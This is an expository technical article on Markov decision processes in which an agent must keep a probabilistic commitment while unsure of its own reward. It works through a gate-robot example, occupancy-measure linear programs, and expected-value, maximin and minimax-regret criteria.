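# Sequential decisions under an uncertain reward, within the policies that keep a commitment

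## An agent with a promise to keep and an unknown reward

In this sequential decision problem, an agent (a robot, program, person or firm) has promised another agent that it will bring something about by a deadline, with at least a stated probability. It also has its own work to do, but does not know for certain what that work is worth. It needs a plan that keeps the promise and does acceptably well on its own work, whichever valuation turns out to be right.

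*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a seller who has to promise goods to one buyer while more lucrative orders may still arrive. The seller wants to stay free to take those orders, but the buyer wants to count on the delivery. *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2023) mentions drone deliveries, household robots and factory lines, where several machines plan separately and cannot tell each other everything. It compares a commitment to a car's turn signal, because other drivers need to know which road the car will take but not its fuel level or the driver's mood. It calls the agent that makes the commitment the *provider* and the agent that relies on it the *recipient*.

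### A robot, a gate and four jobs

In a small example, a robot has promised to have a gate open at the end of its shift with probability at least 0.5. It has time for one job. It can go to the gate, which opens it for certain and earns a reward of 2, or it can work at one of three sites, X, Y and Z, which leaves the gate shut. The reward at each site depends on which of two reward functions, R1 or R2, is the true one, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely.

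| Job | Reward under R1 | Reward under R2 | Average | Gate at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | 2 | 2 | 2 | open |
| Site X | 10 | 0 | 5 | shut |
| Site Y | 0 | 6 | 3 | shut |
| Site Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | shut |

In a variant of the example, the robot can inspect first, which subtracts 0.5 from its reward and reveals which reward function applies. It then does one job as before.

One reason to attach a probability to a promise is that actions can fail. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) is the source of the gate example. In that version, the robot has to flick a switch that works with probability 0.7 at each try. Two tries open the gate with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, and no number of tries makes it certain. A person on the other side who knows this figure can decide whether to wait for the gate or take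 a longer way round. In the simplified example, the gate never fails to open, and the promised probability of 0.5 leaves the robot some room to work elsewhere.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. A state describes everything about the present that matters for what comes next, including the time. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance doesn't depend on anything that happened before s. The reward for taking a in s is a number R(s, a), which can be negative, like the −0.5 for an inspection. The process stops after a fixed number of steps H, the *horizon*, which is 1 in the plain gate example and 2 in the variant with an inspection.

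A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action. Some policies look only at the current state and others at the whole history. "Go to the gate" is a policy, and so is "toss a fair coin, go to the gate on heads and to X on tails". The *value* of a policy π under a reward function R is the total reward it earns on average:

V(π, R) = E[ Σ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1.

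The expectation E averages over the randomness in both the policy and the environment. The coin-tossing policy has value ½ × 2 + ½ × 10 = 6 under R1 and ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 under R2.

An ordinary MDP has one reward function, but here the agent has a list of possible ones, R1 to RK, called *reward hypotheses*. It knows that one of them is true but not which. In the 2016 paper, Zhang and colleagues add a prior, an initial probability for each hypothesis, which the agent revises as it observes the rewards its actions bring. The states, actions and transition probabilities are the same under every hypothesis.

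Durfee and Singh point out that, under that last assumption, learning about the reward doesn't change which states the agent can reach, only how much it gains by reaching them. If a plan opens the gate with probability 0.5 under R1, it does so under R2 as well. So an agent that starts with a plan good enough for its promise can always keep the promise by following that plan and ignoring what it learns about the reward, though this may be a bad way to earn reward. An agent that is unsure about the transition probabilities has no such fallback, since it may discover halfway that its plan was never likely to open the gate.

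### Why the reward may be unknown

A person has to specify the reward function, and people are bad at this. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons. First, people can usually say which outcomes they prefer but find it extremely hard to say by how much, and an MDP needs exact numbers. Second, they have to supply a number for every action in every state, which is a very long list in a realistic problem. Third, they tend to confuse a state's own reward with its value as a way to reach other states. For example, someone filling in the table above might give site X a 10 because it is next to a charging station. If charging also has its own reward, this counts the benefit twice.

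Regan and Boutilier add that the machine cannot simply observe the reward either, except in a few settings with an objective measure of performance. They call the idea that it can a "convenient fiction" of much work on reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward.

Practitioners also struggle to design rewards, as Booth and colleagues showed in 2023 on a test problem called Hungry-Thirsty. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes a study that tested a remedy on a modified version of the problem. The 11 practitioners in the study had to choose reward functions that would satisfy another person's preferences, and the remedy was a measure of how well a reward function agrees with those preferences.

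A second source of doubt is that circumstances can change after the promise, as when the seller may or may not receive better orders. In the story by Durfee and Singh, a crowd may gather near the robot's switch, and at each step there is a 10% chance that the reward for standing there drops by 3. Zhang and colleagues assume that the true reward function stays fixed and only the agent's knowledge of it grows. Their model can still represent the crowd because a state includes the time, so "the crowd comes at step two" can be one reward hypothesis and "the crowd never comes" another. The model doesn't cover an agent whose wishes change in a way that none of its reward hypotheses describes.

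### What the promise does to the choice

Suppose first that the robot has made no promise. Under R1 it should go to X for a reward of 10, and under R2 it should go to Y for a reward of 6. If it cannot find out which hypothesis applies, X has the highest average reward, 5, but the robot may well get nothing. Z is not the best job under either hypothesis, but its reward is never less than 4. So the robot has no single best policy until someone defines "best" for cases where the hypotheses disagree.

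The promise rules out some policies, but the best of those that remain still depends on how the robot handles its uncertainty about the reward. Without an inspection, the robot must now go to the gate with probability at least 0.5. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between the gate and X, it earns 6 under R1 and 1 under R2, an average of 3.5. With Y in place of X, it earns 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. With Z, it earns 3 under both. A robot that cares about the average would choose X, and one that fears the worst case would choose Z. If the robot knew that R2 was true, it would choose Y, which has the lowest average of the three.

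Without the coin, the robot can keep this promise only by opening the gate for certain, which earns it 2. Zhang and colleagues use an equally small example to prove that an agent with a promise to keep may need to randomize. A robot in one state can move to either of two others, and it has promised to reach the less rewarding one with probability 0.5. Tossing a coin earns more than any deterministic policy that keeps the promise. In an MDP without such a promise, an agent never needs to randomize to do its best.

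The inspection makes the problem harder. A robot with no promise would inspect, then go to X if it learned R1 and to Y if it learned R2. After the 0.5 deduction for inspecting, its average reward would be ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 − 0.5 = 7.5, compared with 5 without inspecting. But a robot that chooses its destination this way never opens the gate.

The robot can inspect and still keep its promise. One way is to learn the reward and then toss the coin anyway, choosing between the gate and X under R1, or between the gate and Y under R2. That earns ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 − 0.5 = 4.5. A better plan is to go to X if it learns R1 and to the gate if it learns R2, because opening the gate means giving up 10 to earn 2 under R1, but giving up only 6 to earn 2 under R2. At the start of the shift, the probability that the gate will open is still 0.5, as promised, and the robot expects to earn ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 − 0.5 = 5.5.

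This plan works only if the robot still goes to the gate after learning R2, even though site Y then offers 6 and the gate 2. The robot might reason that it may toss a coin to choose between them, since it promised even odds that the gate would open. But the plan already leaves the gate shut under R1, so adding the coin toss would lower the overall probability of opening it to 0.25. What the robot may do after the inspection therefore depends on what it would have done had the inspection come out the other way, and a robot that considers only its present situation will get this wrong.

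### Where the subject comes from

Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the study of systems made up of several problem-solving programs, studied promises between machines long before anyone combined them with uncertain rewards. In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings argued that all coordination between agents can be reduced to commitments and conventions. A commitment is a pledge to take a particular course of action, which lets other agents plan around it. A convention is a rule for when to reconsider the pledge and what to do then. One convention that Jennings draws from earlier work lets an agent consider dropping a goal once it has reached the goal, no longer believes it attainable, or no longer has a motive for pursuing it.

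Durfee and Singh find such rules logically reasonable but not much help to an agent choosing its next action. If every action carries some risk of putting the goal out of reach, the agent cannot avoid all such actions. And if it may drop the goal on finding a slightly better one, the commitment gives the recipient very little to rely on. The gate robot, for example, finds a better job whatever the result of the inspection, so it could always drop its goal.

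*Handling Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Commitments* (Xuan and Lesser, 1999) introduced probabilities. It distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: the task may fail, the agent may take back its promise because its beliefs and desires change, and the agent may not know how much the promise matters to the recipient. In one example, an agent promises a task that depends on an earlier one, and each succeeds 80% of the time. The recipient should therefore count on a 64% chance of success, which an average quality score would hide. Xuan and Lesser also wanted the agent to announce in advance when it might reconsider, so that the recipient could prepare for bad news. This information is useful, but it describes what the agent will probably do and does not oblige it to do anything.

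Another approach lets either party to a contract leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Sandholm and Lesser first published this idea in 1996 and developed it in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). They preferred it to a contract that lists the events under which it lapses, because such lists grow unmanageably long, nobody can foresee every event, and a party who alone observes an event may lie about it. (The gate robot is in that position, since nobody else sees the result of its inspection.) They proved that penalties can raise the expected payoff of both parties, even though each has a motive to hold out in the hope that the other will leave first and pay.

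A penalty would partly work on the gate robot. If the penalty is 5, a robot that learns R1 still goes to X, for a net reward of 5 against the gate's 2, while a robot that learns R2 goes to the gate, because Y would leave it only 1. The gate then opens half the time. If the penalty is 3, the robot leaves in both cases. The recipient cannot tell which outcome to expect without the robot's own table of rewards. Durfee and Singh therefore object that the recipient can be sure of compensation and still have no idea how likely the gate is to be open.

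Work on MDPs with imprecise rewards went on separately. Regan and Boutilier considered all the reward functions consistent with what a user has said so far, and looked for a policy that would be close to the best one under any of them. Most earlier work on imprecise MDPs had guarded against the worst case, with algorithms mainly for uncertain transition probabilities. In Regan and Boutilier's model, the agent has made no commitment and may choose any policy.

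*Planning and Evaluating Multiagent Influences Under Reward Uncertainty*, a short 2012 paper by Witwicki, Chen and colleagues, first brought the two lines of work together. It suggested that two agents may do better together if the provider makes a weaker promise and keeps more room to adapt as it learns about its reward. Durfee and Singh's gate followed in 2015. Zhang and colleagues (2016) then formalized the combined problem in full, with a list of reward hypotheses, a prior over them, and the promise as a constraint on which policies the provider may follow. Their paper also included an algorithm for revising the plan along the way. Three of its five authors replaced that algorithm in 2020, after finding cases in which a dishonest provider could exploit it for extra reward.

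## Keeping a commitment, and the set of policies that do so

A commitment has a set of target states, a deadline, and a minimum probability of being in one of those states at the deadline. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) write this as ⟨Φ, T, ρ⟩ in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*. For the gate robot, Φ contains every state in which the gate is open, T is the end of the shift, and ρ is 0.5.

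Only the state at the deadline counts, so if the wind could blow the gate shut, a robot that planned to open it early would have to allow for that. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) avoids this complication by assuming that whatever the provider brings about is permanent.

Both the deadline and the probability affect what the recipient does. *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments* (Durfee and Singh, 2016) describes a program that can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability at least 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5, because its faster tool works in fewer cases. A person who gets the two-minute promise prepares to use the result, while one who gets the one-minute promise starts doing the analysis herself as a backup.

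### Three ways to read a promise

A provider that announces a probability of 0.5 may only be making a forecast. In that case, it chooses the plan that suits it best, works out how likely that plan is to open the gate, and reports the figure. If it changes its plan, it sends a new figure. Zhang and colleagues mention Coordinators, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA, in which recipients revised their plans whenever a provider sent an updated probability.

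Suppose the gate robot plans to inspect, then go to X under R1 and to the gate under R2. Its forecast is 0.5. It inspects, learns R2, decides to go to Y instead, and sends a new forecast of 0. Both forecasts were honest, but the recipient could not rely on them.

Researchers who define commitments in formal logic usually describe them by their outcome. In Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2019), one agent promises another to achieve something once a stated condition has been brought about. A provider whose actions may fail cannot guarantee an outcome, but it can drop everything else and make the outcome as likely as possible. Zhang and colleagues find this reading of a commitment in work on detecting abandoned commitments, where an observer concludes that an agent has given up if its actions no longer fit any known plan for the goal. They consider the reading too restrictive, because an agent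 often has to fit several commitments and its own work into the same period. Under this reading, the gate robot would go straight to the gate on every shift and earn 2. The recipient would be certain to get the promised outcome, although it asked for a probability of only 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues treat the commitment as a constraint on the provider's policy instead. From the start, the provider must follow some policy π for which

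Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | s₀, π) ≥ ρ,

where s₀ is the starting state and S_T is the state at the deadline. All the policies that meet this condition form the *commitment-satisfying policy set*, written Π_c. The provider may choose any member of the set for any reason. With a forecast, the probability follows from the policy, but here the provider has to fit its policy to the probability. In a small simulated maze, provider and recipient together earned more under this reading than under either of the others.

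According to Durfee and Singh, the effort a commitment requires depends on the probability promised. A promise of 0.9 requires a policy that would reach the target at least 90% of the time. A promise of 0.1 allows a policy that would reach it only 10% of the time, even if the provider could easily do better.

A provider that follows a permitted policy has kept its commitment, even if bad luck prevents the outcome. Durfee and Singh compare this provider to a doctor whose treatment doesn't work. Patients judge the doctor by whether the treatment met proper standards of care, since no doctor can guarantee a cure. In the version of the gate story with an unreliable switch, a robot that tries twice, as promised, keeps its commitment even on the 9% of shifts when the gate stays shut.

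The constraint also allows the provider to leave the gate closed when it could have opened it. In a variant by Durfee and Singh (2015), the switch always works, but there is a 50% chance that a crowd will make the place unpleasant, and the robot finds out after its first step. With no crowd, it goes on to the switch and earns 1.01 in total. With a crowd, it retreats to a safe spot and earns −0.81, instead of the −5.01 it would have earned by going on. Even when it retreats, the robot has kept a commitment to open the gate with probability 0.5, because at the start there was an even chance that it would. Similarly, the doctor in Durfee and Singh's comparison may stop treating one condition to deal with a more serious one.

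If the provider announced its whole policy and stuck to it, the recipient would know more, but the provider would lose the freedom to choose among policies that are equally good for the recipient. A provider that is still learning what its own work is worth needs that freedom.

### What an outsider can check

The recipient sees whether the gate is open, but not which policy the robot followed. A robot that never meant to go near the gate can claim that its coin came up tails. When the promised probability is 0.5, one shut gate is only weak evidence that the robot broke its commitment.

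Repetition makes a broken commitment a little easier to detect. If a provider promises to deliver with probability 0.9 on each of ten independent occasions and follows a permitted policy each time, the chance that it delivers six times or fewer is at most about 1.3%. A recipient who saw that record would have good reason to be suspicious. But many commitments are made only once, and a low promised probability takes far more occasions to test.

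Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave to future work how others could verify that an agent acted in good faith when they can observe outcomes but not decisions. Their analysis assumes a cooperative provider that needs no incentive to keep its word. Durfee and Singh make the same assumption, and also assume that the provider's model of its environment is accurate, so that it never promises more than it can do. The definition therefore specifies exactly what a willing provider must do, but doesn't give a suspicious recipient a way to check that the provider did it.

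Other researchers start from what the recipient can see. *Promises Kept, Promises Broken* (2008) proposes a measure of how well an agent has met its past commitments. The measure takes timing into account, and agents can adjust it to their own preferences. A recipient can calculate this score without knowing anyone's policy, but luck affects it. A robot that promised two tries at the switch, made both and failed would score worse than one that made the same promise, tried once and happened to succeed.

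### On average, or under every hypothesis

With several reward hypotheses, the condition Pr(S_T ∈ Φ) ≥ ρ is ambiguous, because a provider that learns about its reward may act differently under each one. In their papers of 2016 and 2020, Zhang and colleagues average over the prior:

Σₖ μₖ Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | s₀, π, k) ≥ ρ,

where μₖ is the initial probability of hypothesis k. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, use no prior and require the probability to hold under each hypothesis separately:

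Pr(S_T ∈ Φ | s₀, π, k) ≥ ρ for every k.

If only the reward is uncertain and the provider ignores what it learns, the two conditions are the same, since the policy then reaches the target equally often under every hypothesis. They also coincide when ρ is 1. They come apart when the provider promises less than certainty and acts on what it learns, as the gate robot can do after an inspection:

| Plan | Gate open under R1 | Gate open under R2 | Average | Mean earnings |
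| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect, then X under R1 or the gate under R2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Toss a coin: heads, go straight to the gate; tails, inspect and take the better site | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Inspect, then toss a coin between the gate and the better site | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

All three plans meet the average condition, and the one that earns 5.5 is the best of all plans that do. It fails the every-hypothesis condition because the gate never opens under R1. The best plan that meets this stricter condition earns 4.75, which is 0.75 less. In that plan, the robot tosses the coin before inspecting, so it avoids the inspection penalty whenever the toss sends it to the gate.

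The same thing happens in Food-or-Fire, a test problem by Zhang and colleagues. An agent in a small maze has promised to reach the exit by the deadline with at least a given probability. The maze is equally likely to be empty, contain food worth +1 or contain a fire worth −1. If the agent has promised 0.5, it stays at the food if it finds any and leaves otherwise, so it exits with probability two thirds. If it has promised 0.8, it must also leave at least 40% of the time when it finds food, because ⅔ + ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.8.

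Whether this matters to a recipient depends on when it needs the gate. Suppose an open gate is worth 10 to the recipient if R1 is true and nothing if R2 is true, perhaps because the rush of work that makes site X rewarding also sends traffic through the gate. A recipient that takes the promise of 0.5 to hold under either reward expects an average benefit of ½ × ½ × 10 = 2.5. Under the robot's best plan for the average condition, it gets nothing, because the gate is open only under R2. If the recipient needed the gate under R2 instead, the same plan would give it 5, twice what it expected. The average condition is enough only for a recipient whose need is independent of the provider's reward.

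The average also depends on the prior. If R1 is true four times out of five, a robot whose prior gives even odds will open the gate on only 20% of shifts, instead of the 50% it promised based on that prior. The every-hypothesis condition avoids this error, as long as the true reward function is on the list.

The parties could also agree on a separate minimum for each hypothesis. If the recipient needs the gate only under R1, it could ask for 0.5 under R1 and nothing under R2. The robot would then inspect, toss a coin to choose between the gate and X under R1, and go to Y under R2. It would earn ½ × 6 + ½ × 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, the same as under the average condition, and the recipient would get its 2.5. But the recipient has to say when it needs the gate, which it can't do with a single probability.

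### Describing the policy set with flows

The set Π_c usually contains infinitely many policies, so the provider cannot go through them one by one. Instead, as Durfee and Singh (2015) note, an algorithm can treat the commitment as a constraint without listing the set.

The method replaces each policy by its *occupancy measure*. For every state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes a in s. Because a state includes the time, the agent can be in each state at most once, so x(s, a) is also the probability that the agent gets to s and takes a there. These numbers have to satisfy two conditions, the flow equations:

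x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = δ(s′, s₀) + Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every s′.

Here δ(s′, s₀) is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. One unit of probability enters at the starting state and flows through the process. The left side is the flow out of state s′ through all the actions available there, and the right side is the flow into it.

The unreliable switch shows how this works. A robot at the switch has time for two tries, each of which succeeds with probability 0.7, and it makes the first at once. A flow of 0.7 goes into the state "gate open" and 0.3 into "gate still shut". From the second state the robot can try again or leave, so

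x(shut, try) + x(shut, leave) = 0.3.

At the deadline, the gate is open with probability 0.7 + 0.7 × x(shut, try). If the robot has promised a probability of at least 0.8, then x(shut, try) must be at least 0.1 / 0.7, or about 0.143.

In general, the commitment adds one constraint to the flow equations:

Σ x(s, a) ≥ ρ,

where the sum runs over all actions and over the target states at time T. (If T is the last step, one adds a dummy action with no reward to the final states, so that they have an occupancy too.) This constraint is linear, meaning that it only adds up the unknowns and compares the total with a number.

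To turn an occupancy measure back into a policy, one divides each action's share by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′).

For the robot whose first try failed, this gives 0.143 / 0.3, so it should try again with probability about 0.48. If the total for a state is zero, the policy never reaches that state, so it can assign any action there.

This policy reproduces the flow. At the start, the robot is in s₀ with probability 1, which is the total outflow that the equations assign to s₀. If the probability of being in each state matches its total outflow at one time step, then multiplying it by the policy's probability of taking action a in state s gives x(s, a), and the flow equation gives the right state probabilities for the next step. By induction, the probabilities match the flows at every step up to the deadline. So every solution of the flow equations corresponds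 to a policy, and the commitment constraint selects the policies that keep the commitment.

The value of a policy is linear in x as well: V = Σ x(s, a) R(s, a). Finding the best permitted policy for one reward function is therefore a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a linear expression under linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. If the robot cares about its average earnings and ignores what it learns, it can put the *mean reward* in place of R. This is the average of the reward hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. For the plain gate example, the whole program is

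maximize 2x(gate) + 5x(X) + 3x(Y) + 4x(Z),

with all four numbers nonnegative, a total of 1, and x(gate) ≥ 0.5. The solution is x(gate) = x(X) = 0.5, with a value of 3.5.

A policy that reacts to an inspection needs states that record the result. "Inspected and learned R1" and "inspected and learned R2" become separate states, each with an inflow of 0.5 if the robot always inspects. The average condition is then a single constraint on the total flow to the gate. The every-hypothesis condition needs one constraint for each hypothesis, as in the program of Zhang and colleagues.

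### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The three-state example by Zhang and colleagues proved that a provider may have to randomize, and the linear program shows why this happens in general. The solutions of the flow equations form a solid with flat faces, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at a corner, though other points may tie. Without a commitment, every corner is a deterministic policy. In the gate example, the solid is a tetrahedron whose four corners are "always go to the gate", "always go to X", "always go to Y" and "always go to Z". The promise leaves only the part near the gate corner, which is a smaller tetrahedron. One of its corners is still "always go to the gate", but the other three randomize, each using a fair coin toss between the gate and one of X, Y and Z. The best permitted policy is one of these four corners.

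Some best policy randomizes in at most one state and acts deterministically everywhere else. At a corner, a solution of a linear program has at most as many nonzero unknowns as the program has constraints, not counting the requirement that no unknown is negative. Here there is one constraint for each state the policy can reach, plus one for the commitment. Each of those states needs at least one nonzero unknown, since the agent has to do something there, so at most one state can have two.

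A provider can insist on deterministic policies, but policies that randomize can do strictly better. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds on a gate problem and point out that deterministic policies can open the gate only with certain fixed probabilities. When the promise falls between two of these, the provider has to do more than it promised, so its value falls in steps as the promise rises.

A robot that randomizes must also stick to the result of the toss. After the coin has sent the gate robot to the gate, for a reward of 2, the robot would rather toss again and hope for X, where the average reward is 5. But a robot that keeps tossing until the coin sends it to X is following the policy "always go to X".

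Under a commitment, the best action in a state may also depend on where the provider started, whereas in an ordinary MDP it depends only on the rewards still to come. This is because what the provider must do in one state depends on how often it reaches that state and on how much probability its other routes contribute toward keeping the commitment.

### Impossible promises and several promises

A commitment is *infeasible* if Π_c is empty, meaning that no policy reaches the target with the promised probability. With one try at the switch, the robot can promise at most 0.7, and with two tries at most 0.91. A promise of 0.95 needs a later deadline that allows a third try, which raises the limit to 0.973.

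Before it promises anything, the provider can compute the highest probability with which it can be in a target state at the deadline. Zhang and colleagues do this by replacing the real rewards with a reward of 1 for being in a target state at the deadline and 0 for everything else, then solving the MDP. The optimal value of this modified problem is the highest achievable probability, and a commitment is feasible exactly when the probability it promises is no higher than that. The recipient cannot do this calculation because it doesn't know the provider's MDP.

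When only the reward is uncertain, the limit is the same for the average and every-hypothesis conditions, because the reward doesn't affect which states the robot can reach. When the dynamics are uncertain, the limits can differ. For example, a switch might work with probability 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another. If the hypotheses are equally likely and the robot has one try, it can promise success with probability 0.6 on average, but not under every hypothesis.

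When there are several commitments, each adds one constraint, and the provider must find a policy that meets them all. Zhang and colleagues used several commitments in a problem where a rover collects rocks and has to leave the area on time. On a five-by-five grid with 14 steps, the rover had to be out with probability at least 0.1 by step 5, 0.2 by step 6, and so on up to certainty by step 14. These deadlines guarantee the recipient a gradually rising chance that the rover has left, whereas a single commitment would guarantee nothing before its deadline.

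Promises that are feasible one at a time may be impossible together. The gate robot can promise to open the gate with probability 0.5, or to work at Y with probability 0.6, but not both, because it has time for only one job and the probabilities add up to more than 1. It can promise one recipient 0.5 for the gate and another 0.4 for Y. This leaves a probability of 0.1 for X, and the robot earns 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.7 on average.

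Separate promises also guarantee very little about whether two things happen together. If a robot promises to open a gate with probability 0.5 and to light a lamp with probability 0.5, it can keep both promises by tossing a fair coin to choose which one to do. A recipient who needs both at once should ask for a single commitment whose target states have the gate open and the lamp lit.

### What a commitment costs

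A stricter promise leaves the provider fewer policies to choose from. Every policy that opens the gate with probability at least 0.6 also opens it with probability at least 0.5, so the policy set for 0.6 lies inside the set for 0.5. The provider's best value therefore falls or stays the same as the promised probability p rises.

In the plain gate example, a robot that uses the mean reward goes to the gate with probability p and to X otherwise. Its value is 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p, so raising the promised probability by 0.01 lowers its value by 0.03. Most linear-programming software reports this rate of decrease with the solution, so the provider doesn't have to solve the problem again for each p.

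The reward the robot loses for each increase in p isn't always constant. If the robot can inspect and only has to keep its promise on average, its best value is 7.5 at p = 0, 5.5 at p = 0.5 and 2 at p = 1, with straight lines between these points. Up to 0.5, each extra 0.01 lowers this value by 0.04, because the robot can open the gate under R2, where doing so loses only 4. Above 0.5, it already opens the gate whenever the reward is R2, so the best way to raise p further is to skip the inspection on some shifts and head straight for the gate. This lowers the value by 0.07 for each extra 0.01.

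Zhang and colleagues prove that as p rises, the provider's best value never increases and its graph consists of straight pieces, each at least as steep as the one before. The pieces never become less steep because occupancy measures can be averaged. Averaging those of the best policies for two promises gives a result that satisfies the flow equations, reaches the target with the average of the two probabilities and earns the average of the two values. The best policy for the promise halfway between must do at least that well, so the graph never falls below a straight line between two of its points. The pieces are straight because the best value comes from a corner of the linear program, which moves along a straight edge as p changes until another corner becomes better.

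A provider can therefore make a weak promise while giving up little reward, and sometimes none. If its preferred policy already opens the gate with probability 0.3, it gives up nothing by promising any probability up to 0.3. The provider loses at least as much reward from adding the last few percentage points before certainty as from adding the first few, and may lose far more.

Knowing more about the reward can increase how much the gate robot loses by keeping its commitment. If it knew from the start that R1 was true, each extra 0.01 probability of going to the gate would reduce its expected reward by 0.08, since it would earn 2 there instead of 10 at X. If it knew that R2 was true, the loss would be 0.04. Both losses are larger than the 0.03 it loses when it doesn't know, because a robot that knows its reward has a better alternative to the gate. The loss also depends on how the robot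 judges a policy when the hypotheses disagree. A robot that maximizes its guaranteed reward would put its remaining probability on Z, which yields 4 under both hypotheses, and each extra 0.01 would then reduce that guaranteed reward by only 0.02.

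## Standards for judging a policy across several possible rewards

The gate robot can rule out some policies before it decides how to weigh R1 against R2. It has promised half of its probability to the gate. If it splits the other half evenly between X and Y, it earns 3.5 under R1 and 2.5 under R2. If it gave 0.1 to X and 0.4 to Z, it would earn 3.6 and 2.6, which is better under both. The even split is therefore *dominated*, meaning that another permitted policy does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one. Any policy that goes to the gate more often than promised is also dominated, because Z yields 4 under both rewards and the gate yields only 2.

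Under the undominated policies, the robot goes to the gate with probability exactly 0.5 and divides the remaining probability between X and Z, or between Z and Y. As it shifts that remainder from X to Z and then to Y, its value under R1 falls from 6 to 3 to 1, while its value under R2 rises from 1 to 3 to 4. Any further gain under one hypothesis reduces the value under the other, so the robot needs a standard for deciding which trade-offs to make.

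### Average, worst case and regret

Let Vₖ(π) be the value of policy π under hypothesis k. With the prior μₖ, a robot that maximizes *expected value* solves

max Σₖ μₖ Vₖ(π), over all π in Π_c.

Under *maximin*, it looks only at the hypothesis that is worst for the policy in question:

max minₖ Vₖ(π), over all π in Π_c.

Under *minimax regret*, it first works out the most it could have earned under each hypothesis while keeping its promise, V*ₖ = max Vₖ(π′) over all π′ in Π_c. It then makes its largest shortfall from these figures as small as possible:

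min maxₖ [V*ₖ − Vₖ(π)], over all π in Π_c.

Regan and Boutilier trace minimax regret to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. (Researchers in reinforcement learning also use the word "regret" for the total reward an agent loses during training. Here it means the expected loss of one fixed policy in one run.)

In the example without inspection, let x, y and z be the probabilities of going to X, Y and Z, which add up to 0.5. The gate contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 under either reward, so

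V₁ = 1 + 10x + 4z and V₂ = 1 + 6y + 4z.

With even odds on R1 and R2, a robot that maximizes expected value sets x = 0.5 and gets 3.5, as in the linear program for the gate.

A maximin robot sets z = 0.5 and earns 1 + 2 = 3 under both rewards. It could also earn the same amount under both by mixing X and Y, with x = 0.1875 and y = 0.3125, but that amount would be only 2.875.

Minimax regret compares the robot's result under each reward with the best it could do while keeping its promise, which is 6 under R1, by using X, and 4 under R2, by using Y. Its regrets are therefore 5 − 10x − 4z under R1 and 3 − 6y − 4z under R2. With x = 0.2, y = 0 and z = 0.3, they are 5 − 2 − 1.2 = 1.8 and 3 − 1.2 = 1.8.

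No permitted policy has a smaller maximum regret. If we weight R1 by 0.4 and R2 by 0.6, the average rewards are 2 for the gate, 4 for X, 3.6 for Y and 4 for Z, so no policy that keeps the promise has a weighted value above 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The weighted benchmark is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8, so the weighted regret is at least 4.8 − 3 = 1.8. The larger of the two regrets can't be smaller than their weighted average, so it is also at least 1.8.

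| Standard | Probabilities beside the gate's 0.5 | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Average | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected value | X 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Maximin | Z 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimax regret | X 0.2, Z 0.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

Regan and Boutilier state the guarantee that comes with the last row: whichever reward is true, no other policy would have earned over 1.8 more. In the gate example, this applies to policies that keep the promise, and to averages over the coin tosses. The gap can be larger on a single shift. If R1 is true and the coin sends the robot to Z, it earns 4, when it would have earned 10 at X.

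The minimax-regret robot randomizes among three jobs, whereas a robot with one known reward and one commitment never needs more than two. It randomizes partly to keep its commitment and partly to hedge between the possible rewards. An agent can need to hedge even without a commitment. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions. Under one reward, the first action gives 1 and the second gives 0, and under the other reward these values are reversed. An agent that always takes the same action may get nothing, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin gets 0.5 per step on average under both rewards.

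### Planning for the mean reward

That linear program used the mean reward in place of the two reward functions. The shortcut is exact for any robot that maximizes expected value and ignores what it learns. Its policy has a single occupancy measure x(s, a), the same under every hypothesis, because the transition probabilities are the same and the policy doesn't react to the reward. The order of the two sums can then change:

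Σₖ μₖ Vₖ(π) = Σₖ μₖ Σ x(s, a) Rₖ(s, a) = Σ x(s, a) [Σₖ μₖ Rₖ(s, a)],

where the sums without an index run over all states and actions. The expression in square brackets is the mean reward, so the problem is no larger with a thousand hypotheses than with two. Zhang and colleagues use this as the simplest of their planning methods in 2016, and describe it as locking the robot's belief to the prior.

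The mean reward isn't enough to apply the other standards. The four averages in the gate example don't show that Z is the safe job. If the rewards were certain to equal those averages, a maximin robot would choose X.

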